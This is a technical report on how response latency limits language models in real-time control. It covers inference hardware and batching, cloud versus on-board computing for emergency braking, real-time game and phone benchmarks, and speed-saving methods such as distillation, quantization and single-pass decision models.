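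Groq and Cerebras have designed their newest systems so that other processors can process the input. In NVIDIA's standard arrangement, Vera Rubin GPUs process the input and the Groq chips generate the output. The time to first token then depends on how fast and how busy the GPUs are. In the Kimi K3 results for the GB300, one request in ten waited more than 2.3 seconds for its first token.

None of the fast systems in the table was running one of the strongest models. Gemma 4 31B scores 4 on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability, while GPT-6 Astra scores 43 even at its lowest effort setting. A Groq 3 LPX rack holds 128 gigabytes on its 256 chips. Kimi K3, which Quilici and colleagues put in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, would need about 22 such racks at 8 bits per weight, or 11 at 4 bits. More chips mean more communication between them, so Kimi K3 would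 probably run much slower than Gemma.

Commercial services offer some stronger models at higher speeds. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted in February 2026 that OpenAI claimed 1,000 tokens per second for a new coding model. That month, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, then its frontier model, at six times the normal price.

### Why other users add to the wait

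Fast answers are expensive because of the memory limit. A Blackwell GPU takes about 4 milliseconds to fetch the weights of a 31-billion-weight model. In that time it can calculate one token for a single user, or one token each for dozens of users with little extra delay. Providers therefore batch many requests, which divides the cost of each pass among them.

Each user waits longer as the batch grows. The chip can read the weights once for the whole batch but has to read a separate cache for each user, and with enough users the arithmetic takes longer than the memory reads. New requests also slow those in progress, because a chip processing one user's 100,000-token input has less time to generate output for the others.

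Some operators deliberately delay requests so that they can process them in fuller batches. Quilici and colleagues describe a setting in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, that holds new inputs back for up to 30 passes. In most services for AI agents, they say, the slowest tenth of requests wait at least 0.2 to 5 seconds for the first token, depending on the service. They also found that settings that raise output speed often lengthen this wait. A provider that advertises a high output speed may therefore be a poor choice for a controller that needs ten tokens immediately.

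The MLPerf results show that an operator can use better hardware to serve more people without serving anyone faster. The 48 GB300 GPUs handled 48 requests at a time. With 32 of the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA handled 1,024 at a time, and each chip produced 28 times as much text. Each user received 50 tokens per second, down from 56, and the slowest tenth waited more than 4.7 seconds for the first token, up from 2.3. NVIDIA could have used the newer GPUs to serve each user faster instead. It reports speeds three to five times higher for each user on Vera Rubin when both systems handle the same number of requests.

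LiveKit's *gemma 4* describes the opposite choice, accepting less total output in return for quicker answers. LiveKit sells software for voice assistants, which sound unnatural if they pause too long. On its dedicated GPUs, Gemma 4 31B finished its first sentence after 0.35 seconds and generated 158 tokens per second. Through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, the same model took 1.88 seconds and generated 33 tokens per second. Anyone using a remote model in a control loop can likewise shorten the queue by paying for hardware that is idle part of the time.

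Measures of total computing power do not capture this choice. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on memory and the communication between them as well as arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applied the index to data on chip sales and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index better measures how much work the world's chips can do for agents, but that total can rise a great deal while each answer takes as long as before.

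### On board or over a network

A remote model runs on a faster chip, but its input and output have to cross a network. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, challenge the common assumption that this makes remote computing too slow for controlling physical systems. The remote answer arrives first whenever

network delay < computing time on board − remote computing time

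where the network delay covers the trip in both directions. They tested this on emergency braking, using a driving simulator and object detectors, which are much smaller and faster than language models. A simulated car, truck or motorcycle travelled at 20, 40 or 60 miles per hour towards a stationary obstacle about 300 metres ahead. A camera took ten pictures a second, and the vehicle braked once the detector had found the obstacle in several of them.

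The on-board computer was a Jetson AGX Orin, an older computer in the same family as Jetson Thor. A server with a single workstation GPU stood in for the cloud. The researchers added network delays that they had recorded while sending images to an Amazon data centre in Los Angeles over Wi-Fi and 5G. Each side ran the most accurate detector that could process an image within 100 milliseconds. The on-board computer ran a medium-sized version in 95 milliseconds. The server ran the largest version in 29 milliseconds, and the median network delay of 22 milliseconds brought the total to 51.

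Under normal conditions, the remote detector found the obstacle almost 20 metres earlier than the on-board detector, and the vehicle stopped further away from it. With the on-board detector, vehicles travelling at 40 and 60 miles per hour often stopped close to the obstacle or inside the zone that the researchers counted as unsafe.

The remote system saved 44 milliseconds, which accounts for only 1.2 of those 20 metres at 60 miles per hour. Most of the difference must have come from the larger detector recognising the obstacle from further away. The faster remote chip helped mainly by leaving time to run a better model.

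The remote system's advantage shrank when the network was slow. With delays of 55 to 65 milliseconds, it did about as well as the on-board system, and in one case the command to brake reached a fast-moving truck too late. With the slowest 1% of delays, trucks were unsafe even at 40 miles per hour.

A small extra load from other programs on the same chip raised the on-board detector's computing time to between 100 and 150 milliseconds. Extra load affected the remote GPU less, but under moderate load, vehicles relying on it also became unsafe at 60 miles per hour.

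The paper's theoretical treatment of queues is less convincing. Sharma and colleagues estimate the computing time, including the wait for earlier pictures, as τ ÷ (1 − Fτ), where τ is the time per picture and F is the number of pictures per second. This gives 1.9 seconds for the on-board detector and 0.04 seconds for the remote one. But the formula assumes that pictures arrive at random moments and that processing times vary randomly. A camera delivers pictures at regular intervals, so a detector that takes a steady 95 milliseconds finishes each one before the next arrives. The case for remote computing therefore rests on the simulations.

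For language models the same comparison favours the data centre much more strongly, because their computing times are longer. The 31-billion-weight model takes at least 2.3 seconds to write a 20-token command on Jetson Thor, but 0.08 seconds on a Blackwell GPU, or about 0.1 seconds with the median network delay. Even a 65-millisecond delay is small compared with the more than two seconds saved. A long queue at the data centre could cancel the saving, which is another reason to pay for dedicated hardware.

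Whether either is fast enough depends on the situation. Sharma and colleagues calculate the time available for deciding as

time to react = distance ÷ speed − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If an obstacle appears 100 metres ahead, the car has 1.2 seconds to start braking. A remote language model on dedicated hardware could respond in that time, but the same model on board could not. If the obstacle appears at 70 metres, the car has only 0.2 seconds. An object detector can still respond in time, but a remote language model would have to receive the picture, process it and write a command in less time than most services take to produce a first token.

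Distance adds network delay that faster chips cannot reduce. The 22 milliseconds were for a data centre in the same region, and a round trip through optical fibre to one that is 1,000 kilometres away takes about ten milliseconds. A ship or drone that communicates through a geostationary satellite waits almost half a second, because the request and the reply each travel some 36,000 kilometres up and the same distance down.

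These comparisons also leave out lost connections. The braking tests varied the network delay but did not cut the connection. Vehicles drive through tunnels and areas without mobile coverage, and an opponent can jam a drone's radio link when the drone most needs instructions. During such an outage, no answer arrives until the connection returns, however fast the remote model is.

On-board computing avoids these failures but is limited by the vehicle's power, cooling and memory. The 48 GB300 GPUs in the MLPerf test drew 60 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts each, while Jetson Thor uses at most about 130 watts. An electric car could power a data-centre GPU but would lose some range. A small camera drone uses about 100 watts to stay in the air, so even Jetson Thor would cut its flight time roughly in half. Chips also slow down when they get too hot, so a computer that meets its deadline on a cool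 test bench may miss it on a hot day.

Data-centre operators buy new chips every year or two, whereas a car may spend 15 years on the road with its original computer. A manufacturer that relies on remote computing can give old cars a faster model without replacing their hardware.

The manufacturer still has to plan for lost connections. Sharma and colleagues suggest having the remote system detect obstacles early and the on-board system process the warning further. If the connection fails, the on-board computer has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, using a model small enough to respond in time on about a hundred watts.

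## Experiments that stop or slow the clock

Researchers can test whether a model loses a game because it is slow or because it lacks skill by having it play the same game in real time and again with the game paused while the model chooses each move. If it loses both times, a faster chip would help little.

Slowing the game gives a finer measurement. If a model needs ten seconds per answer and the game runs at a sixteenth of its normal speed, only 0.63 seconds of game time pass during each answer. The model is in the same position as one that answers 16 times faster in the normal game. A slowed test therefore estimates how the same model would play on faster hardware, assuming the hardware shortened every part of the delay equally.

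### One hundred games at five speeds

The most carefully controlled test of this kind is *Gym-Anything-RT*, which has 100 small games that a model plays from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. In one, the player must enter a code by clicking keys on an on-screen keyboard that keeps turning irregularly in three dimensions. AI coding agents wrote the games. Each game comes with a solver that can read its hidden state and win, which proves the game can be won. Other agents then looked for faults and shortcuts, such as a brake that would let a player stop the moving parts.

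Every game also has an untimed version with the same goal, controls and difficulty. In the untimed keyboard game, the keys stay in place while the player decides. In the untimed version of a cooking game, the food reaches its golden point and stays there. The table gives pass rates at the highest of five difficulty levels.

| Model | Live game | Untimed counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 9% | 66% |
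| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna, extra-high effort | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 can play most of these games but lose nearly all of them when the clock runs. The two Qwen models, small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, lose even the untimed games, so their live scores are not evidence about speed. GPT-6 Luna falls between these two groups. Even at the easiest level, it passed only 15% of the live games and 35% of the untimed ones, partly because it had trouble working out unfamiliar controls. When the researchers gave it written rules for the games that require such exploration, its live pass rate across all levels rose from 11.3% to 16.2%.

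The researchers then ran the live games at reduced speed. Models often take more than ten seconds to choose an action, so the second column shows how much game time passes during a ten-second answer.

| Clock | Game time per ten-second answer | Astra, extra-high effort | Astra, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 10 s | 9% | 8% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 s | 17% | – |
| 16 times slower | 0.63 s | 48% | – |
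| 64 times slower | 0.16 s | 57% | 42% |
| Stopped | 0 s | 75% | 58% |

The largest gain comes between 4× and 16×, as the game time that passes during a ten-second answer falls from a few seconds to well under one. This is strong evidence that delay causes most of Astra's failures in these games, since the model, games and controls are the same in every row.

The 64× row also suggests how Astra might perform on faster hardware. Astra writes about 47 tokens per second through OpenAI's service, and 64 times that is about 3,000. NVIDIA's Groq chips reach this speed today, but with a far weaker model. If Astra ran that fast and its other delays shrank just as much, it would still fail 43% of the games.

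Reasoning for longer barely helps at normal speed, because the time it takes cancels out the better decisions. At extra-high effort, Astra passed one more game in a hundred than at low effort, while the average attempt took 7.2 minutes instead of 4.3 and cost $4.50 instead of $2.76. With the clock stopped, the same extra effort was worth 17 points. (Astra did much better live, at 31%, when it could write scripts to watch the screen and click on its behalf.)

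Stopping the clock probably exaggerates the effect of delay. In the live and slowed games, the model receives a single screenshot after each action. In the stopped games it receives three to six frames covering up to 0.8 seconds, so it can see which way things are moving. Luna's results suggest that the extra frames help. Stopping the clock raised its pass rate from 20.4% to 31.4% on untimed counterparts that involve following changes over time but do not require a quick response. *Gym-Anything-RT* takes this gain as a sign that models have trouble interpreting changing scenes, apart from any problem with speed.

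The 48-point rise from normal speed to 64× is therefore a cleaner estimate for Astra than the 66-point rise to a stopped clock. It may be slightly low. Attempts at 16× were limited to one hour, which is less than four minutes of game time, and running out of time counted as failing.

For comparison, one of the researchers played 20 of the games at normal speed, seeing each for the first time, and won nine (45%), in an average of 2.2 minutes per game. Astra matches that rate only when the clock runs about 16 times slower. With only 20 games, the player's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%, but even 26% would be nearly three times Astra's live rate. Someone who designs such games is also not a typical player. The researcher did not play with the clock stopped, so nobody knows how many of the failures came from lack of time.

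The researchers chose and revised the games so that delay would hurt. A game qualifies only if it meets three conditions:

- A player cannot win by following a fixed timetable without looking at the screen.
- The last moments on the screen contain enough information to choose an action that will still be right after a short delay.
- A useful action loses value because the game changes, and not merely because a countdown is running.

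For 64 of the games, the coding agents had to write a new version because the earlier one either did not need real-time action or let the player avoid it. Astra's 9% therefore measures how well it copes where delay matters, and does not measure how common such tasks are in practice. Under the second condition, a slow player could also in principle compensate by forecasting, but only over the short delay for which the recent frames are informative. An answer that takes ten seconds usually takes far longer than that.

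### Quick models against capable ones

Pan and colleagues compared models that differ much more in speed. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, is unrelated to Realtime-Bench, which uses a token clock. It has 180 tasks in six types of game, and they set aside 60 of these, ten from each type, for the final scores. The model reads a text description of the game and picks from a list of legal actions. Its score is its progress towards a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake, with 100 for reaching the target.

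The main comparison is between GPT-6.1 Sol, at about 19 seconds per answer, and the decision model Jev, at about half a second.

| Game | Sol, paused | Sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 |
| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 |
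| Bird (flapping through gaps) | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.85 | 1.51 | 28.31 | 13.51 |

Sol wins five of the six games when they are paused but loses all six when they keep running. Its live score in Snake is one piece of food in ten games, compared with about 36 pieces per game when paused. In Tetris, the pieces fall one row every 0.2 to 0.45 seconds, so a piece lands within nine seconds on the usual 20-row board. Half of Sol's Tetris answers took more than 31 seconds, by which time at least three pieces had landed without its control.

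Jev also loses more than half its average score when the games keep running while it computes its answers. Its average falls to 10.9 at one and a half times the normal speed and to 6.6 at double speed. Half a second per answer is therefore still slow for these games, even though the normal speeds were not demanding. Temple, for example, ran at 30% to 70% of its original speed.

Speed alone does not produce a good score either. Pan and colleagues tested 13 models live:

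| Model | Kind | Mean latency | Average live score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JevK5 4B | decision | 0.25 s | 7.42 |
| StartLux 4B | decision | 0.28 s | 12.22 |
| Clef-flash 9B | decision | 0.31 s | 7.66 |
| GLiClass | decision | 0.40 s | 4.42 |
| Open-Jev-2B | decision | 0.41 s | 1.65 |
| mini-Jev | decision | 0.47 s | 4.01 |
| Jev | decision | 0.52 s | 13.51 |
| Clef 27B | decision | 0.65 s | 16.34 |
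| StartLux 27B | decision | 0.82 s | 16.62 |
| decision-model-preview | decision | 0.87 s | 3.80 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | language | 1.60 s | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | language | 7.72 s | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | language | 18.97 s | 1.51 |

The quickest model scores less than half as much as the best one, which takes three times as long. Open-Jev-2B answers in 0.41 seconds and does about as badly as Sol, probably because it chooses poor moves, whereas Sol chooses good ones too late. Only Sol and Jev also played with the games paused, so for the other models the table cannot separate the effect of poor moves from that of late ones. The StartLux and Clef models each come in two sizes, and the larger model is slower and scores higher in both cases. As long as answers arrive in less than a second, extra ability seems to raise scores more than extra speed does.

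That changes when a slightly longer answer misses a deadline. In Snake, where the snake moves every 0.67 seconds, Clef 27B had a median latency of 0.58 seconds and scored 22.71. StartLux 27B had a median latency of 0.86 seconds and scored 2.35. These are different models, so speed may not explain the whole gap, but StartLux 27B did much better than Clef 27B in Tetris and Temple.

Small differences in this table mean little. Jev scored 8.63 on the ten River tasks in the final test and 20.35 on another ten River tasks that Pan and colleagues used during development. Its overall average was 13.51 on one set and 16.38 on the other, so the order of the top three could easily change with a different choice of tasks. The gap between Jev and Sol is much too large for the choice of tasks to explain.

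The latencies in the table also depend on where each model ran. Most of the decision models ran on a GPU in the laboratory, while Jev and the three language models responded over a network. But a network trip takes a fraction of a second, so it cannot account for a latency of 19 seconds.

The way a player gives commands affects how much delay it can tolerate. In Bird, the model chooses one of eight flapping schedules, and the bird keeps following the last one until the next answer arrives. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is why Jev did as well when the game ran live as when it paused, though they did not test the explanation separately. Sol takes far longer to answer than a schedule can usefully cover, and its score still collapsed in the live game.

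RealtimeBench also gave models an easier task than controlling a machine from camera images. The game program supplied positions, visible hazards and estimated times to contact, so the models did not have to find the pipe or the enemy in an image. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, the models had to work from screenshots and operate an unfamiliar interface. Delay hurt the strongest models' performance in both benchmarks, but scores cannot be compared across the two.

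### Older models, phones and fires

Delay was not always the main obstacle. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models from early 2025 on ten games, most or all of them from the 1990s. The best model completed an average of 0.48% of each game. In a second version, which used three of the games and paused them while the model was deciding, the best score was 1.6%.

The average score was about three times higher with pausing, 1.6% instead of 0.48%, because it was taken over three games instead of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reached only one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through *Kirby's Dream Land*, whether the game was live or paused. Zhang and colleagues report that the models did make more progress between checkpoints when the game waited, but still made basic mistakes unrelated to time. One model used up all its ammunition on an enemy that was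 already dead. In *The Legend of Zelda*, models saw that the door was at the bottom of the screen and kept pressing "down" wherever their character was standing.

Later in 2025, delay also became a clear problem in smartphone tasks. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, introduced Gaia2, a benchmark in which an agent uses the apps on a simulated phone. Its timed tasks last up to five minutes and require the agent to act at the right moment. For example, the agent might have to ask colleagues who is ordering a taxi, wait three minutes for a reply, and order one itself if nobody answers.

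Researchers at Meta controlled the clock in two ways. In the default mode, the simulation stops while the model is computing and then jumps forward by the time the model took. In "instant" mode, every action takes one second of simulated time, however long the model took. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 8.2% of the timed tasks in default mode and 26.7% in instant mode. GPT-5 at high effort went from 0% to 34.4%, so it could do about a third of the tasks but was too slow to pass any of them in default mode.

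These tasks allow minutes where a game allows fractions of a second, so a reasoning model can be too slow even for office work. But even in instant mode, the agents failed to complete about two-thirds of the tasks. Some of these required several actions at nearly the same moment, but the agents' software allowed only one action per step.

The default mode was also easier than real use because it left out time lost to server errors and repeated requests. When the researchers let the clock run while they queried commercial models over the internet, scores were lower, largely because the providers limited the number of requests. The researchers did not publish those scores because they could not reproduce them reliably.

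The closest of these experiments to a physical machine puts a simulated robot in a disaster. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, used HAZARD, a simulator in which a robot rescues objects from a fire, a flood or a strong wind. HAZARD normally waits while the robot decides. The researchers made each decision cost

frames lost = decision time in seconds × 30, rounded up

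because the simulator runs at 30 frames per second. The fire spreads during those frames while the robot stands still. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 13 seconds per decision, or about 390 frames, which is a quarter of the 1,500 frames that a fire or flood lasts.

The score is the share of the objects' total value that the robot saves. A damaged object counts for half its value. The table gives averages over the three disasters.

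| Controller | Decision time | Score, simulator waits | Score, delay counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.05 s | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 4.00 s | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 s | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Simple rule-based program | 0.00 s | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Counting the delay reverses the order of the three language models. The oldest and weakest ranks first because it has time for 11 actions, while Claude has time for four. A program that follows fixed rules beats Claude and comes close to GPT-5. Delay also hurts a conventional search program, which plans by simulating many possible futures. It falls from 0.75 to 0.25 in the fires because it, too, takes more than four seconds per decision.

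These results depend on the assumption that the robot stops while the model chooses its next action. A robot that continued its last action would lose less time, but it might walk into the flames. Zheng and colleagues list this assumption among the study's limitations, along with running some models on remote servers whose speed varies from day to day.

None of these scores measures fitness for driving or combat. Winning 48% of games at 16× slowdown is impressive progress, but a driver who handled only 48% of emergencies would be dangerous. The games are also fast throughout, whereas a car journey is mostly routine driving with a rare emergency, so the delay in that emergency matters much more than the average delay. The simulations leave out the time brakes take to work and, apart from a few scripted enemies, opponents who try to exploit a slow reply. The experiments are still relevant to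 driving and combat because they show that a capable model can lose most of its performance to delay alone, and that its score with the clock stopped does not reveal this.

### How a paused benchmark hides the delay

Benchmark software usually runs a loop that waits as long as necessary for each answer. The environment is in the same state whether a model answers in half a second or ten minutes, so a fast model and a slow one can earn the same score. Wen and colleagues print this loop next to their real-time version, which adds little more than a time limit on thinking and a default action for when the limit runs out.

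Pausing the environment while the model thinks is fair for many tasks. In SWE-bench, which *ARE* names as a benchmark that pauses, agents repair software, and a faulty program stays the same while an agent reads it. Pausing is less clearly fair in τ-bench, the other benchmark *ARE* names, because it simulates customer service, where a real customer might give up and leave.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, test agents on 170 tasks in 34 browser games and pause the game during each decision so that the scores reflect the quality of the decisions. They note that a two-second delay while the game is running may be long enough for a character to fall off a platform, and they offer a second version of the benchmark in which the games don't pause.

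A score measured with the clock paused can lead someone to choose the wrong model or setting for a live job. GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score on Gaia2, 42.1%, compared with 18.2% at minimal effort. On the timed tasks alone, it passed 5.2% at minimal effort, 2.3% at low effort and none at high effort.

A benchmark that pauses while the model thinks also hides the delay that reasoning causes. Wen and colleagues measured the effect of this delay with three simple games in which the world moves on after the model has written a set number of tokens. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per move and 0.05 when it had 4,000. At 50 tokens per second, 4,000 tokens take 80 seconds, so the agent failed at a pace that a person would find extremely slow. An agent that kept its answers short held its score as the pace increased, but its score fell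 from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

Training normally uses the same waiting loop, so a live failure may not be only a hardware problem. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to play Frogger and Snake in games that waited for it. When the games stopped waiting and allowed only 50 tokens per step, about one second of output at Astra's speed, the model lost at least 97% of its reward.

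The researchers then trained the same model against a running clock, which they started slow and gradually sped up. They inserted each new view of the game into the model's reasoning as soon as it was available. The table shows the reward in Snake at 50 tokens per step. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.02 | 0.01 |
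| Game keeps running | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| New views arrive during reasoning | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Clock speeds up gradually | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The model improved from 0.02 to 0.85 because it learned how much to think before acting and how to use what happened in the meantime. Faster hardware was not the cause, since all four versions wrote at the same speed and faced the same clock. The model also kept reasoning. Even under the greatest time pressure, the agents trained to reason against the clock did at least as well as one trained to answer without any reasoning.

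Part of the gap between live and paused scores may therefore arise because models learn to think too long in training that never penalises it. The size of this effect in the strongest models is unknown. Qwen3-4B was trained on the games it later played, and its advantage was smaller on the unfamiliar task, which was still a version of Snake. *Gym-Anything-RT* could provide training material for a broader test, but it has so far been used only to evaluate models trained in environments that paused while they thought.

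## Experiments with smaller, distilled and single-pass models

On the same chip, a model answers sooner if it has fewer weights, stores them in fewer bits or writes less text, but any of these changes can make its decisions worse. In the live games of Pan and colleagues, the fastest model was far from the best. An engineer therefore has to know how much ability a model loses with each gain in speed, and how much ability the task requires.

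### Fewer weights and fewer bits

Distillation starts with a large set of inputs like those the finished model will face. A large model, the teacher, answers them, and the developer saves its text or the probability it gives to each possible next token. A smaller model, the student, then predicts the same answers, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ T log S

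where T is the teacher's probability for a token, S is the student's, and the sum runs over all the tokens the teacher might have written. Suppose the teacher looks at a traffic scene and gives 0.70 to "brake", 0.25 to "ease off" and 0.05 to "steer". A student that saw only the final answer would learn to brake. From the probabilities it also learns that easing off was a plausible alternative and steering was not.

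The developer can also remove the reasoning from the teacher's answers before training the student on them, so that the student learns to answer directly. *System1-Arena* credits this method to Yu and colleagues (2024). The method removes the largest part of the delay, but some problems require step-by-step reasoning. *System1-Arena* cites an experiment by Ziabari and colleagues (2025) in which quick answers did better on common-sense questions and slow ones did better on arithmetic and symbolic problems.

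Companies already sell distilled models for live use. In July 2026, OpenAI released a model for voice conversations, GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, which OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes as a faster and cheaper distilled reasoning model.

*System1-Arena*, a recent paper, measures how much worse smaller models perform. It tested models of many sizes on 78,362 questions about topics from phishing emails to medical triage. The open language models below answered without reasoning, on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models partly on the outputs of larger ones.

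| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Median latency | GPU time per question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 65.0% | 50 ms | 112 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 59.3% | 30 ms | 27 ms |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 39.2% | 27 ms | 8 ms |
| Qwen3.5-9B (newer) | 9 billion | 65.3% | 77 ms | 36 ms |

Going from the Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights to the one with 8 billion lowers accuracy by about six points and saves 20 milliseconds. Going from 8 billion to 0.6 billion lowers accuracy by another 20 points and saves only three milliseconds, because fixed overheads make up most of the remaining latency. There is therefore little reason to use the smallest model in a data centre, but there may be on an onboard computer, where memory is much slower. At 8 bits per weight, Jetson Thor takes at least 117 milliseconds to read the 32-billion-weight model once, 29 for the 8-billion one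 and about 2 for the 0.6-billion one.

The larger model's GPU time is more than twice its latency, which suggests that it ran on several H100s at once, and a vehicle would not have that many.

These figures show that newer models lose less performance at a given size, since Qwen3.5-9B matches the older Qwen3-32B with less than a third of the weights. The effect of distillation cannot be isolated, because nobody tested an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 trained without a teacher.

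Quantization keeps the number of weights and rounds each one. In its simplest form, the program takes a small group of weights, finds the largest and sets a step size, s, so that the available whole numbers just cover the range. It then stores each weight w as

n = w ÷ s, rounded to the nearest whole number

and the chip recovers an approximate weight by multiplying n by s. With 4 bits, n can run from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7, the step is 0.1, so the program stores 0.33 as 3 and the chip reads it back as 0.30. A weight of 0.04 becomes zero. With 8 bits, n runs from −127 to 127, and 0.33 comes back as 0.331. A single unusually large weight makes the step coarser for its whole group, which is one reason why rounding hurts some parts of a model more than others.

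Some quantization methods round only the model's weights, which speeds up generating output. Others, such as SmoothQuant, also round the intermediate results, so the chip can do its arithmetic in the shorter number format. This speeds up processing the input as well.

### A trading simulation and a fighting game

The right amount of rounding in a model depends on how much harm late and wrong answers do. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two simulations: HFTBench, which simulates high-frequency trading, and StreetFighter, a competitive fighting game. Its method, FPX, chooses a model size and a level of precision to suit the task. FPX raised the win rate in StreetFighter by up to 80% and the daily yield in HFTBench by up to 26.52%.

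In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, a fairly large model with light compression earned the highest daily trading yield of all the candidates. The model had 14 billion weights, and FPX stored 20% of its linear layers (which hold most of the weights) in 4 bits and the rest in 8.

Moving a fifth of the model from 8 bits per weight to 4 saves little time. A model of this size takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits and 14 at 8 bits. With a fifth of it at 4 bits, it takes up about 12.6, so each token takes at most a tenth less time than at 8 bits throughout. Most of the saving comes from the step from 16 bits to 8, which, according to the paper, is typically almost lossless. The further reduction can still be worthwhile if a rival is only slightly slower.

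Smaller models were quicker but often missed the most profitable patterns or wrote answers too unreliable to turn into trades. Speed makes this worse, since

profit per hour = trades per hour × average profit per trade

A model that loses one cent per trade loses $10 an hour if it makes 1,000 trades an hour, and $20 if it makes 2,000. A slow trader that stays out of the market loses no money while it waits.

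In StreetFighter, a player who does nothing gets hit, so a mediocre move now can be better than an excellent one later. But extra speed has little value once a model answers faster than its character can move. Each move takes a fixed time of about 200 milliseconds. A model that needs 400 milliseconds per answer therefore makes half as many moves as one that needs 200, while a model that needs 100 makes no extra moves and only has slightly fresher information. On this reasoning, a player should use the largest model that answers within 200 milliseconds.

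An engineer might therefore choose different models for two jobs with equally tight deadlines. Neither simulation tests physical control, where a wrong action can be as damaging as it is in trading and inaction can be as damaging as it is in a fight.

### Fitting an answer to a time budget

FPX picks a model to suit the task, whereas *TimeBill* (Fan, Zou and Ma, 2026) keeps the model fixed and adjusts how it handles each request so that the answer arrives within a set time. The paper treats even a good answer as a system failure if it arrives late.

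The method first estimates how long the answer will take. Reading an input of N tokens takes

reading time = aN² + bN + c

and writing one token takes

writing time per token = pM + q

where M is the number of tokens whose intermediate results the model has in its cache. Fan and colleagues find the five constants by timing the model on the actual hardware. The unknown is the length of the answer. To predict it, they train a small language model on the lengths of the large model's past answers. The small model picks a range, the program takes the top of the range, and it multiplies this by a safety factor.

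If the estimate exceeds the budget, the program discards part of the cache after the model has read the input, aiming to discard no more than the budget requires. This makes M smaller and each token quicker to write, but the model loses some of what it read. Fan and colleagues report that this method completed more tasks in time while maintaining answer quality.

This helps more when the input is longer. Suppose p is one microsecond, q is 20 milliseconds, and the answer is 50 tokens. With a 10,000-token input, each token takes about 30 milliseconds to write and the whole answer takes 1.5 seconds. Discarding half the cache reduces this to 1.25 seconds. With a 200-token input, the cache accounts for only 0.2 milliseconds per token, so discarding all of it would save about a hundredth of a second. A controller that receives a few dozen numbers also has a short input and would save similarly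 little.

Such a controller may benefit more from the estimate than from the discarding. If the estimate shows that an answer will be late, the controller could switch to a fallback without waiting for the deadline to pass. But the estimate can be wrong, and a larger safety factor makes late answers less common without ruling them out.

Simply interrupting the model at the deadline is worse. *System1-Arena* tested four open models by cutting off their reasoning after a set number of tokens and taking the answer at that point. After 128 tokens, Google's DiffusionGemma was right 56.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% without reasoning. With up to 2,048 tokens, all four models did better than without reasoning, and Qwen3.8-27B rose from 70.2% to 75.6%. So a little reasoning can be worse than none, at least when the model, like these four, has no information about the limit. Training against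 a running clock, which helped a small model so much in Snake, might avoid some of this loss.

### Choosing without writing

A decision model returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. A program then chooses the most probable option, or takes a safer action if none is probable enough. The questions in *System1-Arena* have three forms: yes or no, a choice among 2 to 255 options, and a score on a scale of 2 to 10 levels.

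TypeSafe AI released its decision model, Jev, on 14 September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), claims that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, which would make it 40 to 200 times faster than existing models of equal ability on suitable questions. Almeida also writes that Jev cannot hallucinate. This is true only in the narrow sense that Jev must choose from a list of answers, and it can still choose the wrong one.

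In *System1-Arena*, Jev's median latency was 321 milliseconds, within Almeida's range. The commercial language models took 1.3 to 6.7 seconds on the same questions, so Jev was about 4 to 21 times faster. That speedup is well below the claimed factor, partly because the researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as each model allowed. Jev's accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna and 81.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

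Jev is also cheap, which matters because a control loop calls the model continuously. At five requests a second, an hour of control takes 18,000 requests. At the prices in *System1-Arena*, these would cost about $0.94 with Jev and $187 with Claude Opus 5.5.

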